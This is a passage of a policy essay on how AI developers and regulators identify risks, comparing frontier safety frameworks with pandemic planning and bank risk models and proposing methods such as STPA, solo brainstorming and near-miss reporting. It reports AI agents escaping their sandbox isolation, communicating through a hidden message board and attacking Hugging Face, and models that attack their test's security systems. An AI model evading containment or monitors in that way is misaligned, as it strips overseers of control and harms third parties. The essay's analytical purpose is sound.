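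A more basic limitation is that a threshold can only confirm a hazard someone has listed. If dependence on AI had also reached a dangerous level in 2026, no developer's framework would have recorded it. The success on cyber offence is therefore a good reason to keep that hazard on the list, but only weak evidence that the list is complete.

OpenAI had also anticipated part of the attack on Hugging Face in the framework. When explaining the "High" threshold, it warned that models able to get around sandboxes could undermine its ability to track every other risk.

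### Who is able to act

OpenAI's results also support the second premise. In tests with attempted jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Astra may behave differently outside the test, but a developer clearly can change how its own model behaves, and it has no comparable way to protect a country's tax revenue.

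The premise is much weaker for multi-agent risk. A company that runs a thousand agents on its own computers controls their training, their permissions and their contact with one another, and nobody else can intervene as quickly. Yet harm from such a group could count as structural under Shah and colleagues' definition if fixing any one agent would not have prevented it. Their reasons for leaving structural risks to others don't hold for a developer's own agents, though they make sense for an arms race between states.

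Finding a structural harm is a separate task from fixing it, and the claim that such harms are governments' responsibility conflates the two. Suppose staff at a ministry accept 60% of an AI system's draft decisions unchanged in the first year and 98% in the third. The supplier may be able to see this change in its logs well before a minister hears of it. The supplier has no authority to reorganise the ministry, but it could report the change to someone who does.

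Leaving structural risks to governments also works only if governments look for them. The Code's chairs found that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for scanning the frontier of AI, and the UK has narrowed its own institute's work to security. Shah and colleagues call for effective governance alongside technical work, and do not argue that structural risks should go unexamined. They point out that the same training methods could help a regulator hold models to loosely worded rules, but the regulator would still need to have identified the problem first.

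### Whether lists can change

Defenders of the lists can reply that developers add hazards as they learn more. Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. The second addressed deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that its developer does not share, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025). The third added harmful manipulation. The fourth, from April 2026, added a level for "stealth and situational awareness" so that the company would act on some signs of misalignment before a model reached its main threshold.

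Manipulation is the most interesting addition because it depends on how people respond. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that when Google DeepMind added it, a representative said the company had developed new evaluations that included human participants. In the method Google DeepMind (2026) later described, researchers record people's attitudes and randomly assign them to a comparison without AI or to a model that may or may not be explicitly instructed to steer them. They then measure attitudes again and observe what people do. The company still calls its threshold "exploratory", which shows that a developer can list a hazard before it has settled how to measure it. The experiments also show that a hazard that depends on more than the model need not be too vague to test.

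But the additions all concern what a model can do or might try to do, not how groups of agents behave or how much society depends on AI. A hazard removed from a list can also still receive attention. After removing persuasion from its list, OpenAI continued to restrict political campaigning with its products and to investigate influence operations, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

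Events can also force a company to revise its framework. OpenAI promised its latest rewrite of the Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training After Hugging Face*. Gradual loss of control is much less likely to prompt a rewrite.

### The opposite complaint

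Not all critics of the lists want more attention for slow and diffuse risks. In December 2024, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face argued that the first draft of the Code was already too speculative. The draft named six systemic risks: CBRN uplift, cyber offence, manipulation, loss of control, automated AI research and large-scale discrimination.

Jernite considered CBRN uplift a remote concern and wrote that loss of control lacked a clear definition or threat model. He thought manipulation depended too much on context to be tested in a model. He did not consider automated research a risk, though he thought it might make other risks worse. He saw better evidence for cyber offence and discrimination, but doubted that anyone could assess them properly without knowing how people would use the model.

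He thought the draft had almost entirely missed the most likely source of harm, which was companies deploying immature AI on a huge scale. One of his examples was faulty AI-written code that caused an outage like CrowdStrike's in 2024, when a bad update to security software crashed computers around the world. Another was a system that summarised people's histories so badly that they lost unemployment benefits. Nobody in these cases intends harm, and the model may have no capability that would count as dangerous under a framework.

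Jernite's explanation of the draft resembles the argument that risk identification drifts toward familiar hazards. The drafters needed measures that developers might accept, and several large developers had already published frameworks on the same topics. He wrote that the appeal of building on these frameworks was easy to see, but that doing so made it harder for people outside those companies to be heard. He wanted independent researchers to lead risk identification, with developers supplying the information they needed.

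Hugging Face had an interest in the outcome, since it hosts models from many small developers who would struggle to comply with demanding rules. That interest may help explain why Jernite stressed the burden of preparing for unlikely catastrophes, though it does not make the argument wrong. Google DeepMind's researchers work for a company that already tests for the hazards they put first.

| Hazard | Critics who say searches drift | Jernite (2024) | Shah and colleagues (2025) |
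|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift | Familiar and favoured | Remote | A priority, as misuse |
| A model escapes control | Familiar and favoured | Speculative | A priority, as misalignment |
| Faulty AI-written code causes a global outage | Not their main concern | Likely and neglected | Left out, as a mistake |
| Society slowly comes to depend on AI | Neglected | Not discussed | Probably left out, as structural |

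Critics of the measurability criterion suggest that developers favour hazards with good evidence, while Jernite considers some of the hazards on developers' lists speculative. These complaints give conflicting explanations of the lists because they refer to different kinds of evidence. Developers rely on tests for biological weapons, whereas the evidence for wrongly refused benefits consists of real cases, though few developers would call them catastrophic. Gradual loss of control has neither tests nor real cases to support it, so replacing the developers' standard with Jernite's would not help get it listed.

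Events since 2024 have supported parts of both positions. Cyber offence, which Jernite thought had better evidence, has advanced fastest. Loss of control is harder to dismiss now that agents have ignored their limits and attacked Jernite's employer. However, the cause was a badly run evaluation, which is close to the immature deployment he had warned about. CBRN uplift remains unsettled. OpenAI introduced stronger precautions in 2025 when its models began to show advanced biological skills, and the lack of attacks could mean either that the danger is small or that the precautions work.

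### Planning for influenza

We know what happened in two other fields after experts concentrated on a familiar hazard. Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), the first from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". From 2005 until just before Covid-19, the government's risk assessments described pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency facing the UK. Officials put its likelihood at 3% a year, based on three pandemics in the twentieth century.

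The assessments contained only two scenarios for infectious disease. The 2019 version assumed 820,000 deaths in an influenza pandemic and 200 in an outbreak of a new disease other than influenza. The second scenario was based on the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003. An expert committee had advised that such an outbreak was likely, but that nobody could yet say how likely or how severe. The health department turned this advice into a scenario for a small outbreak, and planners had no reason to prepare separately for a coronavirus pandemic.

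The experts were right about influenza, which Hallett agrees was and remains the greatest pandemic risk. But that does not justify leaving out the next largest risk. With the government's earlier figure of 750,000 deaths, a 3% chance each year of an influenza pandemic amounts to an average of 22,500 deaths a year. If a coronavirus pandemic had a 1% chance each year of killing 200,000 people, the average would be 2,000. That is about an eleventh of the influenza figure, but at least ten times the figure for the small outbreak on the list, even if that outbreak happened every year.

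The fourth premise, about scarce attention, came up at the Inquiry. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency-planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, said that officials could not plan for everything and lacked the capacity to develop several pandemic scenarios. She said they had relied on building general capabilities that they could quickly adapt. But the government virtually abandoned its influenza strategy as soon as Covid-19 arrived, and it had no system for testing and tracing that it could scale up. Planners could have noticed this gap by adding just one scenario, in which a new disease spread widely and contact tracing might slow it.

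Agreement between governments was also weak evidence that their priorities were right. Scotland published its own risk assessment in 2018, but its officials had largely replaced the UK population figures with Scottish ones, so its matching priorities added little to the evidence from the UK assessment. Similar lists from AI developers are strong evidence of a hazard's importance only if the companies reached them independently, and several have openly borrowed from one another.

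Hindsight makes the omission look more obvious than it was. If influenza had come first, the same plans might have earned praise, and a public inquiry rarely examines all the omitted hazards that never occurred. Hallett also recommends giving less weight to likelihood, which is easier to accept after an unlikely event has happened. If planners took that advice far enough, they would have no way to shorten a list of hazards, since almost anything can be catastrophic in theory.

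But some of the criticism came before the pandemic. A 2010 review of the swine flu response raised the concern that people would treat a single worst-case scenario as a prediction. The government's chief scientific adviser urged more attention to prevention in 2013 and 2014, and his successor warned in July 2019 that the assessments did not properly capture how risks affect one another. These warnings were about methods and did not predict a coronavirus pandemic, but they show that people can see a search is too narrow before they know what it will miss.

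The pandemic case applies best to hazards that closely resemble listed ones. SARS and MERS had already shown that coronaviruses could cause deadly outbreaks, much as earlier research had shown that groups of AI agents could coordinate. A developer that tests one agent's hacking skills could add a test with several agents, just as planners could have added a second pandemic scenario. The case applies less to gradual loss of control, because there is no earlier, smaller incident to study.

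### Measuring each bank and missing the system

Banking before 2008 is a closer analogy to the structural risks. *The Turner Review* (2009), the UK Financial Services Authority's report on the financial crisis, criticised the industry's reliance on value-at-risk. A bank calculates this by working out how much its current investments would have gained or lost on each day of a past period, often about a year, and finding the loss that was exceeded on only 1% of those days. If that loss is £10 million and the rules require capital of three times that amount, the bank must hold £30 million.

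Banks developed value-at-risk in the early 1990s, and regulators then adopted it. It became the foundation of the international capital rules for trading, which let banks calculate their required capital with their own models, according to the Bank of Canada's *Procyclicality and Value at Risk* (2012). Regulators with powers over the whole financial system were using a measure designed for individual firms.

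Each bank's model left out the effect of the bank's own trades on the market. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 banks each hold £500 million of the same bonds and must keep their value-at-risk below £10 million. After a bad month, the models' estimates double to £20 million. Each bank tries to sell half its bonds, £5 billion in total. The price drops, the estimates rise again, and the banks have to sell more. Their combined sales create a danger that none of the models included, even though every bank followed its rule.

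A low risk measurement could itself increase the danger. After a calm year, value-at-risk fell and banks took larger positions, so *The Turner Review* warned that risk to the whole financial system may be highest when measured risk is lowest. AI safety tests could create a similar problem. If a model passes, more hospitals and ministries will probably adopt it, and each adoption increases the damage a shared fault would cause, even if the test result is accurate for the model on its own.

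Hindsight affects this case too. *The Turner Review* lists value-at-risk as one of many factors in the crisis, alongside high borrowing, flawed credit ratings and global economic imbalances, so better risk models might not have prevented it. RiskMetrics Group (2009), which sold risk models and so had an obvious commercial interest, called criticism of the mathematics "now obligatory" and disputed some of the review's reasons for rejecting value-at-risk. But it also raised other objections to value-at-risk, and still saw a place for short-term risk measures in the rules. A measure that works well for one bank's daily trading can still fail as a guide to the whole financial system.

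The case most directly undermines the third premise. InsureReinsure reported that Lord Turner, who led the review, called the failure to look at the big picture "far more important" than any failure in supervising individual firms. Giving governments responsibility for structural harm did not help when they relied on the industry's own measurements. AI regulators could repeat this mistake if they ask only for test results on one model at a time.

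Banking also differs from AI in ways that weaken the comparison. Banking crises had happened many times before, and banks keep accounts that let regulators see much of what banks owe one another. Nobody has comparable records of how far societies depend on AI. But system-wide measurement was difficult in finance too. *The Turner Review* called it "impossibly difficult" to calculate fully how far the financial system as a whole was funding long-term loans with short-term borrowing, yet still recommended that regulators track the trend as best they could.

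## Ways to keep the search open

In the invented example near the start, an unfamiliar hazard had a 0.6 chance of passing each of four stages, and about 1.3 out of ten reached the final list. Raising that chance to 0.9 would increase the number to 1.9 if done at one stage, 2.9 at two, and 6.6 at all four. So a better brainstorming session achieves little if a committee later drops most of the ideas. Most proposed remedies act on a single stage, so a developer would need several of them.

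### Listing risks alone, before the taxonomy

A team can weaken the influence of a standard risk taxonomy by consulting it last. Each member first writes down risks alone. The team then pools and discusses the lists, and only afterwards checks the taxonomy for anything everyone missed. This order reduces anchoring on other people's examples.

The evidence for working alone comes from research on brainstorming. In 1958, Taylor, Berry and Block asked people to brainstorm for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. When they pooled the ideas of four people who had worked alone, counting each idea once, they found nearly twice as many as a real group produced. Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, had claimed a year earlier that the average person could think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) listed 22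 experiments comparing people working alone with groups. People working alone did better in 18, and the four that found no difference all used groups of two.

Diehl and Stroebe traced most of the loss in their experiments to the rule that only one person speaks at a time. People who are waiting may forget an idea or decide it is no longer relevant. The effect also extends beyond students. In *Individual and group electronic brainstorming in an industrial setting* (Dornburg, Hendrickson and Davidson, 2008), employees worked on a difficult problem from their own organisation, and those working alone produced at least as many ideas as groups did.

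Diehl and Stroebe review two older experiments that are also relevant to risk workshops. In one, people who believed that everyone else in the group was experienced offered the fewest ideas and said they felt inhibited. An economist in a room full of virologists might react the same way. In the other, people produced more ideas when they thought each member was working on a different object. A developer could similarly ask one person to think about courts, another about banks and a third about schools.

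Having more ideas does not necessarily mean having better ones. Pooled individual lists had higher total quality in all six studies that measured it, but a longer list almost always has a higher total. Other measures of quality showed no consistent pattern. Carpenter (2007), in *Audit team brainstorming, fraud risk identification, and fraud risk assessment*, found that teams of auditors had fewer ideas about possible fraud than individuals did, but more good ones. Looking for fraud is much closer to risk identification than most brainstorming tasks are, so her result is a good reason to keep the group discussion after people write their individual lists.

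This method cannot supply knowledge that nobody on the team has. Eight weapons specialists working alone will probably all list weapons risks. A developer would also need people from other fields, and could take further candidate risks from expert panels and horizon scanning.

### Working backward from harms

A team that starts with a model and asks what it can do tends to find capabilities. A team can also work backward from an unwanted outcome and ask what would have to happen first. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) recommends doing both, using the backward search to check for what the forward search missed.

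Suppose the outcome is that thousands of creditworthy people cannot get a loan from any bank. This could happen if every bank rejected the same applicants because all the banks had bought credit-scoring tools built on one model. Someone searching forward might have recorded "can assess loan applications" as a capability, tested its accuracy at one bank and stopped there. Searching backward from the outcome leads to the banks' shared dependence on one supplier.

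The method makes structural risks easier to find because the team doesn't need to begin with an attacker or a faulty model. But someone still has to choose the outcomes. Wisakanto and colleagues allow newly imagined harms as well as known ones, though they also value backward analysis for staying close to real cases. A team that took all its outcomes from an incident database would miss any harms the database omits. It could instead start from things people want to protect, such as a fair trial or a reliable supply of food, and ask how each could be lost.

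### STPA on three cooperating agents

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Nancy Leveson's work on accidents, looks for unsafe interactions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* summarises her central claim that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with poor control and unsafe interactions among parts that each work as designed. STPA therefore addresses the main weakness of methods that examine one component at a time, which is that they can miss these interactions.

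Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, mention a company whose human-resources (HR) agent processes new staff and must coordinate with an IT agent that gives them access and a finance agent that sets up their pay. The same three agents would have to act when somebody leaves. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages, which would run as follows in this case:

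1. **Losses and hazards.** The company does not want to lose customer data. A hazard is a state that could lead to this loss, such as a former employee with a working account.
2. **Control structure.** The team draws who instructs whom and what information comes back. The HR agent tells the IT agent to close accounts and the finance agent to stop pay. Both report back, and a manager can overrule all three.
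3. **Unsafe control actions.** The team takes each instruction and asks how it could cause a hazard.
4. **Loss scenarios.** The team works out why each unsafe action might occur.

STPA prescribes four questions for the third stage. The table applies them to the instruction to close an account.

| What could be wrong with the instruction | Example |
|---|---|
| The HR agent doesn't send it | A former employee can still read customer records |
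| The HR agent sends it when it shouldn't | A current employee with the same name loses access during an emergency |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The account closes a week after the employee has joined a competitor |
| It stays in force for the wrong length of time | A suspension for parental leave ends too early, and a stranger uses the idle account |

The fourth stage might reveal a deadlock. Suppose the IT agent keeps a departing employee's account open while the company still owes them money, so that they can download their payslips. The finance agent holds back the final payment until the account has closed, because an open account may mean the person still has a company laptop. Both rules are sensible, and testing either agent alone would reveal nothing wrong. Together, the rules leave a former employee with access to customer records and no final pay. The company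 could fix this by requiring every account to close within 24 hours of departure, whatever the finance agent reports.

A similar analysis might have helped OpenAI before July 2026. STPA would have prompted staff to ask how the people responsible for keeping agents apart would learn that the agents were in contact, and what would happen if they never found out. These questions are easy to pick out in hindsight, but a full analysis would have produced many others.

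Engineers already use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) widely in aviation, rail, cars and defence. In a pilot at Google that Mylius cites, two engineers worked part-time for five months, using STPA to study the reliability of a service. Google concluded that finding the defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. It made this judgment in hindsight and about an ordinary service, but the pilot took little staff time. Mylius found that AI developers' frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no systematic method for finding hazards.

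### What related methods found in 2026

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) has since applied STPA and two related methods to a case closer to frontier AI, a generic AI company that uses a coding agent internally. The paper reconstructs the company's safeguards from developers' public documents.

The STPA analysis showed that a correct decision to shut down an agent could come too late because approval took too long or an alert was waiting in a queue. The study also used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which checks whether a plan assigns every safety task to someone. The public documents named someone who could expand an agent's deployment but nobody who could restrict it. Four other tasks, including assessing catastrophic risk and pausing the system, had no named owner. Companies may have assigned these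 tasks privately, but the result shows that STECA can find missing authority that people looking only for dangerous capabilities would overlook.

The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is the most useful for slow harms. Analysts use it to check whether normal variation in everyday work could add up to a dangerous result even if every control works. Carlucci and colleagues describe a company in which exceptions to the access rules accumulate, staff remove alerts that have never caught anything, and review rules stay the same while the agent writes more code. Suppose each reviewer checks 20 changes in an eight-hour day, or one every 24 minutes. If the agent's output quadruples and the company hires no more reviewers, each has six minutes per change, and review becomes much weaker even though nobody has broken a rule.

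They also describe a cycle in which the agent's code and tests become the standard by which reviewers judge its later work. Any consistent bias in the agent would then enter the tests that are supposed to catch it. Testing the model before release would not reveal this, because the problem develops over months of use.

Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of these candidate hazards occurs at a real company. They accept that other analysts could draw the system differently and find other hazards. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it is poorly suited to cases where an agent deliberately evades its monitors.

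They also drew the system boundary around the developer and counted only the developer's losses, because including society would have made the analysis too diffuse. This was reasonable for a study of internal use, but a company that always made the same choice would never find gradual loss of control in society. Even with a wider boundary, people would have to agree on which losses count. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) notes that engineers have traditionally applied STPA where people agree on what is unsafe, such as an aircraft that could crash. There is no such agreement about a richer society in which people have less influence.

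### Searching by aspects of the system

Wisakanto and colleagues propose an aspect-based method designed to stop assessors from returning to the same few attack scenarios. Assessors go through four categories: what the system can do, what it knows, what its surroundings allow it to do, and which parts of life it could affect. They divide each category into more specific aspects and apply three techniques.

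An AI tutor for schoolchildren shows how these methods work. Its aspects include skill at explaining mathematics, knowledge of child psychology, and daily contact with each pupil. In **bottleneck analysis**, assessors imagine one aspect at its highest plausible level while the others stay the same. If the tutor kept a detailed memory of each pupil for ten years, it would have a record no teacher has ever had. In **competence–incompetence analysis**, they ask what harm could come from success as well as from failure. The tutor might teach thousands of pupils the same mistake, or teach so well that schools stop training teachers. In **aspect interaction analysis**, they combine aspects, such as a long memory and skill at persuasion.

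Looking for harms caused by AI systems that work well helps correct the drift toward familiar and measurable hazards, because structural and gradual risks often involve such systems. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that these harms are harder to predict than failures and are likely to be larger.

The method explicitly favors breadth over depth, on the view that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is better than a precise answer to the wrong one. But the number of combinations to consider grows quickly. A system with 30 aspects has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. For larger combinations, the suggested approach is to catalogue threats that people already know or have imagined, which brings back the problem the method was meant to solve.

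Familiar hazards can also return at the most detailed levels, which Wisakanto and colleagues filled partly with known failures from research and practice. They advise assessors to add more from specialist catalogues and the AI risk repository, and warn that the supplied entries are only illustrations. The fault-tree experiments suggest that such a warning does little to help people think of what is missing.

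*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, calls the approach robust and defensible. It points out that traditional risk assessment assumes engineers can largely specify in advance how a system might fail, which is hard for AI. This is a good reason to try something else, but it does not show that the aspects help people identify hazards better. A blind comparison like the one suggested earlier for standard lists could test this by having one team use the aspects and another start from a blank page.

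### Red-teaming and audits without a fixed brief

In open-ended red-teaming, testers explore a working model and report anything that worries them. This can reveal behaviour that nobody had imagined, which no paper exercise can do. However, the method is better at finding failures that a tester can demonstrate in one session. A chatbot that makes users slightly lonelier over two years might show no problems in an afternoon of testing. Wisakanto and colleagues add that testers often can't tell whether they have brought out everything a model can do, so failing to find a capability doesn't prove that it is absent.

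Automated auditing allows far more tests. One language model converses with the model being tested, and another scores the transcripts. A person usually starts each conversation with a seed instruction, such as "find out whether the model will hide a mistake from its manager".

The choice of seeds affects which risks an audit explores. Suppose an audit runs 100 conversations from each of 50 seeds, and 45 of the seeds concern deception, sabotage or weapons. Of the 5,000 resulting transcripts, 4,500 start from those three subjects. The testing model may move into other areas, but the scoring model could miss what comes up there if the scoring guide has no category for it. The large number of transcripts could then make the search seem broader than it was.

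A developer could ask people outside the field, such as teachers and trade unionists, to write some of the seeds. Staff could also read a random sample of the transcripts that the scoring model considered harmless. Reading 2% of them, or about 100 transcripts, would take only about 17 hours at ten minutes each. This could reveal categories missing from the scoring guide, though a sample of that size could easily miss a rare behaviour.

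Using models to suggest hazards for people to analyse carries a similar danger. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model generate candidate scenarios for their STPA study and warned that this can skew which scenarios analysts consider. Mylius hopes models will take over more of this work from scarce experts. If that happens, a developer will need people who haven't seen the model's suggestions to identify some hazards.

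### Publishing what the developer rejected

Finding more candidate hazards does not help if the developer drops them at screening. A developer could publish a register of the hazards it rejected, with its reasons and the evidence that would make it reconsider. Outsiders could then see whether it rejected a hazard as unlikely, as somebody else's responsibility or merely as hard to test.

Carlucci and colleagues did something similar on a small scale by reporting two ideas they had discarded. They dropped one, about an agent leaking information through side effects, as unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. They dropped the other, about the decay of the company's control systems, as ordinary software quality management. A reader can question the second reason, since OpenAI also treated its agents' activity as an ordinary security problem in early July 2026, shortly before the attack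 on Hugging Face.

AI developers have adopted little of this so far, and SaferAI found that few explain in their frameworks why they left risks out. Cohere partly does, which at least allowed critics to respond to its argument.

A public register could fail if the developer gave the same stock reason for every entry or included only hazards that were easy to reject. To prevent such selection, outsiders could submit hazards and the developer would have to answer each one. Some details in the register could also help attackers. Carlucci and colleagues recommend two levels of disclosure for sensitive operational data, with a summary for the public and the full figures for an auditor bound by confidentiality, and a register could do the same.

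### Criteria in words and a protected budget

A hazard without a good test can survive screening if the developer accepts criteria stated in words. Other industries have such criteria, and Ziosi and colleagues describe one, the principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A developer that applied this to groups of agents would have to show that it had taken every reasonable precaution, such as recording all messages between agents and making sure that one person could stop the whole group. It would not need to calculate the probability of a coordinated attack.

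The word "reasonably" is the weakness, because the developer would normally interpret it for itself. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for panels that would give the public and other affected groups a say in which risks are acceptable. A panel could judge whether an omitted precaution was too expensive or merely inconvenient, but it would need information that the developer controls.

European transport regulators use another principle, under which a new system must not introduce more risk than the best existing one. This avoids the need for an absolute limit, but the result depends on which system is used as the baseline. If a developer compares each model only with its predecessor and accepts a 5% increase in risk as negligible each time, the risk will have doubled after 15 releases. Ziosi and colleagues warn that such shifting baselines can hide a growing risk across the industry.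 Comparing every model with the level of risk on a fixed date would expose the increase.

A developer could also reserve part of its safety budget for staff who work only on unlisted risks. In the simplified model of a safety team described earlier, unlisted risks would then no longer compete with listed ones for effort. For example, a team of 20 that reserved 10% of its effort would have two people whose work did not depend on the next weapons evaluation.

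The support for this is theoretical, and no formula gives the right share. A manager facing a release deadline may also borrow the two people for other work and not return them. Even if they keep their reserved time, they may spend it on risks closely related to those already listed, much as OpenAI's research categories mostly resemble its tracked ones. The developer could help protect the reserve by publishing how the staff spent their time and which of their candidate risks led to new tests.

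### Simulating groups of agents

Some unfamiliar risks remain unanalysed because testers examine one model at a time. Reid and colleagues recommend simulating the whole group of models and then increasing its real-world exposure in stages. They also suggest studying data from actual use, comparing the results with a baseline and red-teaming the group.

The company with three agents could begin by testing them on invented employees. It could then let the agents propose actions on real cases while people still did the work, and later give the agents control in one small office. At each stage, it could compare the three agents with a single agent doing the whole job. If the group made more mistakes, the company would have reason to examine how the agents interacted.

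Two of the six failures that Reid and colleagues describe are especially easy to miss. In "monoculture collapse", agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. In "conformity bias", agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them. Suppose three agents check an invoice, and each misses 20% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.8%. If they always make the same mistakes, all three will miss 20%, so the second and third checks add nothing. Testing each agent alone would give the same result in both cases.

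Simulations have already produced relevant results, including the driving experiment and the shared-resource benchmark described earlier, but Ziosi and colleagues judge that multi-agent assessments remain underdeveloped. Even carefully built simulations can leave out what matters most. OpenAI designed its evaluation to keep the agents apart and did not plan for what they did after finding a way around the barriers. To capture that behavior, a simulation that permitted contact would have had to let the agents invent their own channels and roles.

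Reid and colleagues limit their advice to agents under one organisation's control, so their method does not directly cover pricing software at rival petrol stations. A regulator might have to run that simulation, because no company could legally or practically test its competitors' systems.

They also stress validity, meaning that a test must measure what it is supposed to measure and its results must match what happens in practice. A simulation in which every agent behaves politely may be perfectly repeatable and still be poor evidence of how agents behave under pressure. They therefore want several kinds of evidence to support a result before anyone relies on it.

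### Measuring dependence and human influence

Statistics about how people use AI might show gradual loss of control, which a simulation of a few agents would not. Useful indicators could include how many essential services can run for a week without AI, how many depend on the same supplier, and how often people change an AI system's decision.

If officials reject fewer of an AI system's drafts each year, the drafts may have improved or the officials may have stopped checking them. A ministry could find out which by secretly planting errors in the drafts. If staff caught 160 out of 200 planted errors in the first year and 60 out of 200 in the third, their oversight would have weakened, even if the drafts had also improved. The ministry would have to remove the planted errors before they affected anyone, and staff might start looking for them instead of real problems.

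Carlucci and colleagues propose similar measures for a company's internal agents. These include the delay between an alert and a response, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the access rules. They write that current AI laws do not generally require companies to disclose such figures. These indicators are more practical than national ones because a company already holds the data, but they describe only one developer rather than a whole society.

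Some of the data for a wider measure exists. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish information about where companies deploy models, how people use the resulting applications, and what harm follows. Anthropic and OpenAI have published anonymised statistics on use, but disclosure across the industry is limited, and researchers often have to reconstruct the rest from surveys and voluntary reports. Data from two companies cannot show how much a country depends on all AI companies combined.

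Even with better data, people would still disagree about what it meant. People already depend on electricity, and most would not call that a loss of control. Measuring dependence cannot settle how much is too much. But a government could choose a level of dependence at which it would investigate, and do so before the ministries that use AI had a strong interest in defending the result.

### A foresight unit for the AI Office

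Regulators also need someone to look for risks that companies have not reported. The foresight unit that the Code's chairs proposed for the AI Office could do this without the urgent deadlines other staff face. It could suggest risks for companies to consider and notice when several companies' reports omit the same hazard.

The chairs made this proposal in their own statement, and it is not binding. They also wanted the European Commission to review the Code regularly, perhaps every two years, and to allow emergency updates in rare cases. Regular reviews would give a foresight unit a way to get its findings into the Code, but a company could release several models between reviews.

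The chairs wanted to staff the unit with people who had done outstanding technical work on frontier AI. They would quickly understand a new capability, but many would come from the companies and institutes that built the present lists, and they might know little about labour markets or public administration. The unit would be better placed to find structural risks if it also hired a few economists, sociologists and competition lawyers. It would also need protection from requests to help with urgent deadlines.

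### Reporting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Collecting near misses gives people more cases to study when they look for risks, and can reveal a hazard before anyone is hurt. Signatories to the Code must consider near misses when listing candidate risks, but the Code's reporting duty concerns serious incidents.

According to the European Commission's text, waiting for a serious incident is a problem because information about what led to it is often scattered, and may be lost or overwritten by the time the company notices. For example, OpenAI unknowingly wiped its agents' message board before the attack on Hugging Face.

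A useful rule would specify which events staff must report, so that they don't have to judge an event's importance. For example, it could require them to report any contact between agents that were supposed to be isolated. This rule would have required OpenAI's staff to report the agents' message board when they noticed it in May 2026. If someone had then investigated, the company might have understood the danger before running the evaluation.

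People may keep quiet if a report could damage their career or their company. The Code's chairs recommended a dedicated channel at the AI Office where whistleblowers could report anonymously and have the same rights as when using national channels. The channel would help when a company suppresses a warning, but less when nobody recognises an event as a warning. Gradual loss of control may also produce no near misses, so detecting it would require the indicators described above.

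### Giving structural risks to public bodies

Companies search for risks from their own models and have no view of their competitors' customers, so public bodies could take responsibility for risks that no developer can see as a whole. A competition authority could examine pricing software across a market, a financial regulator could check how many banks rely on one model, and a statistics office could measure dependence on AI.

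The arrangement would work best if developers still had to report what they could see. For example, a supplier might notice that ministries had stopped changing its system's drafts, and the public body could then find out whether the same was happening elsewhere. If governments took over the whole task, a developer could stop looking for structural risks and say that somebody else was responsible. Without a right to the developer's data, governments would also be unable to carry out the task they had taken on.

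Public bodies would also need more staff. The Code's chairs supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the full team implementing the AI Act to 200. They said governments have to compete with AI companies for the same experts, and urged the Commission to recruit faster and pay more. An economist who studies dependence on AI may be easier to hire than an engineer who builds frontier models, so the shortage may affect this part of the work less.

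### Whether a compulsory search becomes a paper exercise

A company required to search for unlisted risks could hold one meeting a year, copy last year's minutes and send them to the regulator. The thousands of duplicated risk sections on Hugging Face show how easily people can copy an answer to an open question when nobody checks it.

Auditors have experience with a similar duty. An American auditing standard required a brainstorming session about fraud on every audit, and *Impact of the type of audit team discussions* (Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa, 2009) reports that international standards also required such discussions. *Auditors’ Use of Brainstorming in the Consideration of Fraud* surveyed auditors about sessions on 179 audits and found that quality varied considerably. It also found some evidence that after good sessions, auditors' assessments followed the warning signs more closely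 and their tests followed the assessments more closely. Poor sessions probably wasted time.

So a compulsory search can be useful, but the rule alone is not enough to make it useful. The auditors were also describing their own sessions, and they were looking for a kind of harm their profession knows well. AI developers looking for unlisted risks would have less to guide them, and a regulator would find it harder to tell a good search from a bad one.

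The regulator could check what the search changed by asking for a candidate risk from the past year that led to a new test, a new safeguard or a report to another body. A company with no example would have to explain why. Asking for a few well-argued candidates would probably work better than demanding a long list, since the fault-tree research found that people who strain to produce many reasons can end up more confident that nothing is missing.

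A regulator could also test the process directly. Independent experts would describe an imaginary AI system with a serious hazard outside the listed categories, and the company's team would search the description for risks without being told what the hazard was. Finding it would show some ability to look beyond the list. Companies might learn to pass this test, as they learn to pass others, so the hazard would have to change each time. The experts would also have to come from outside the small group that wrote the original lists.
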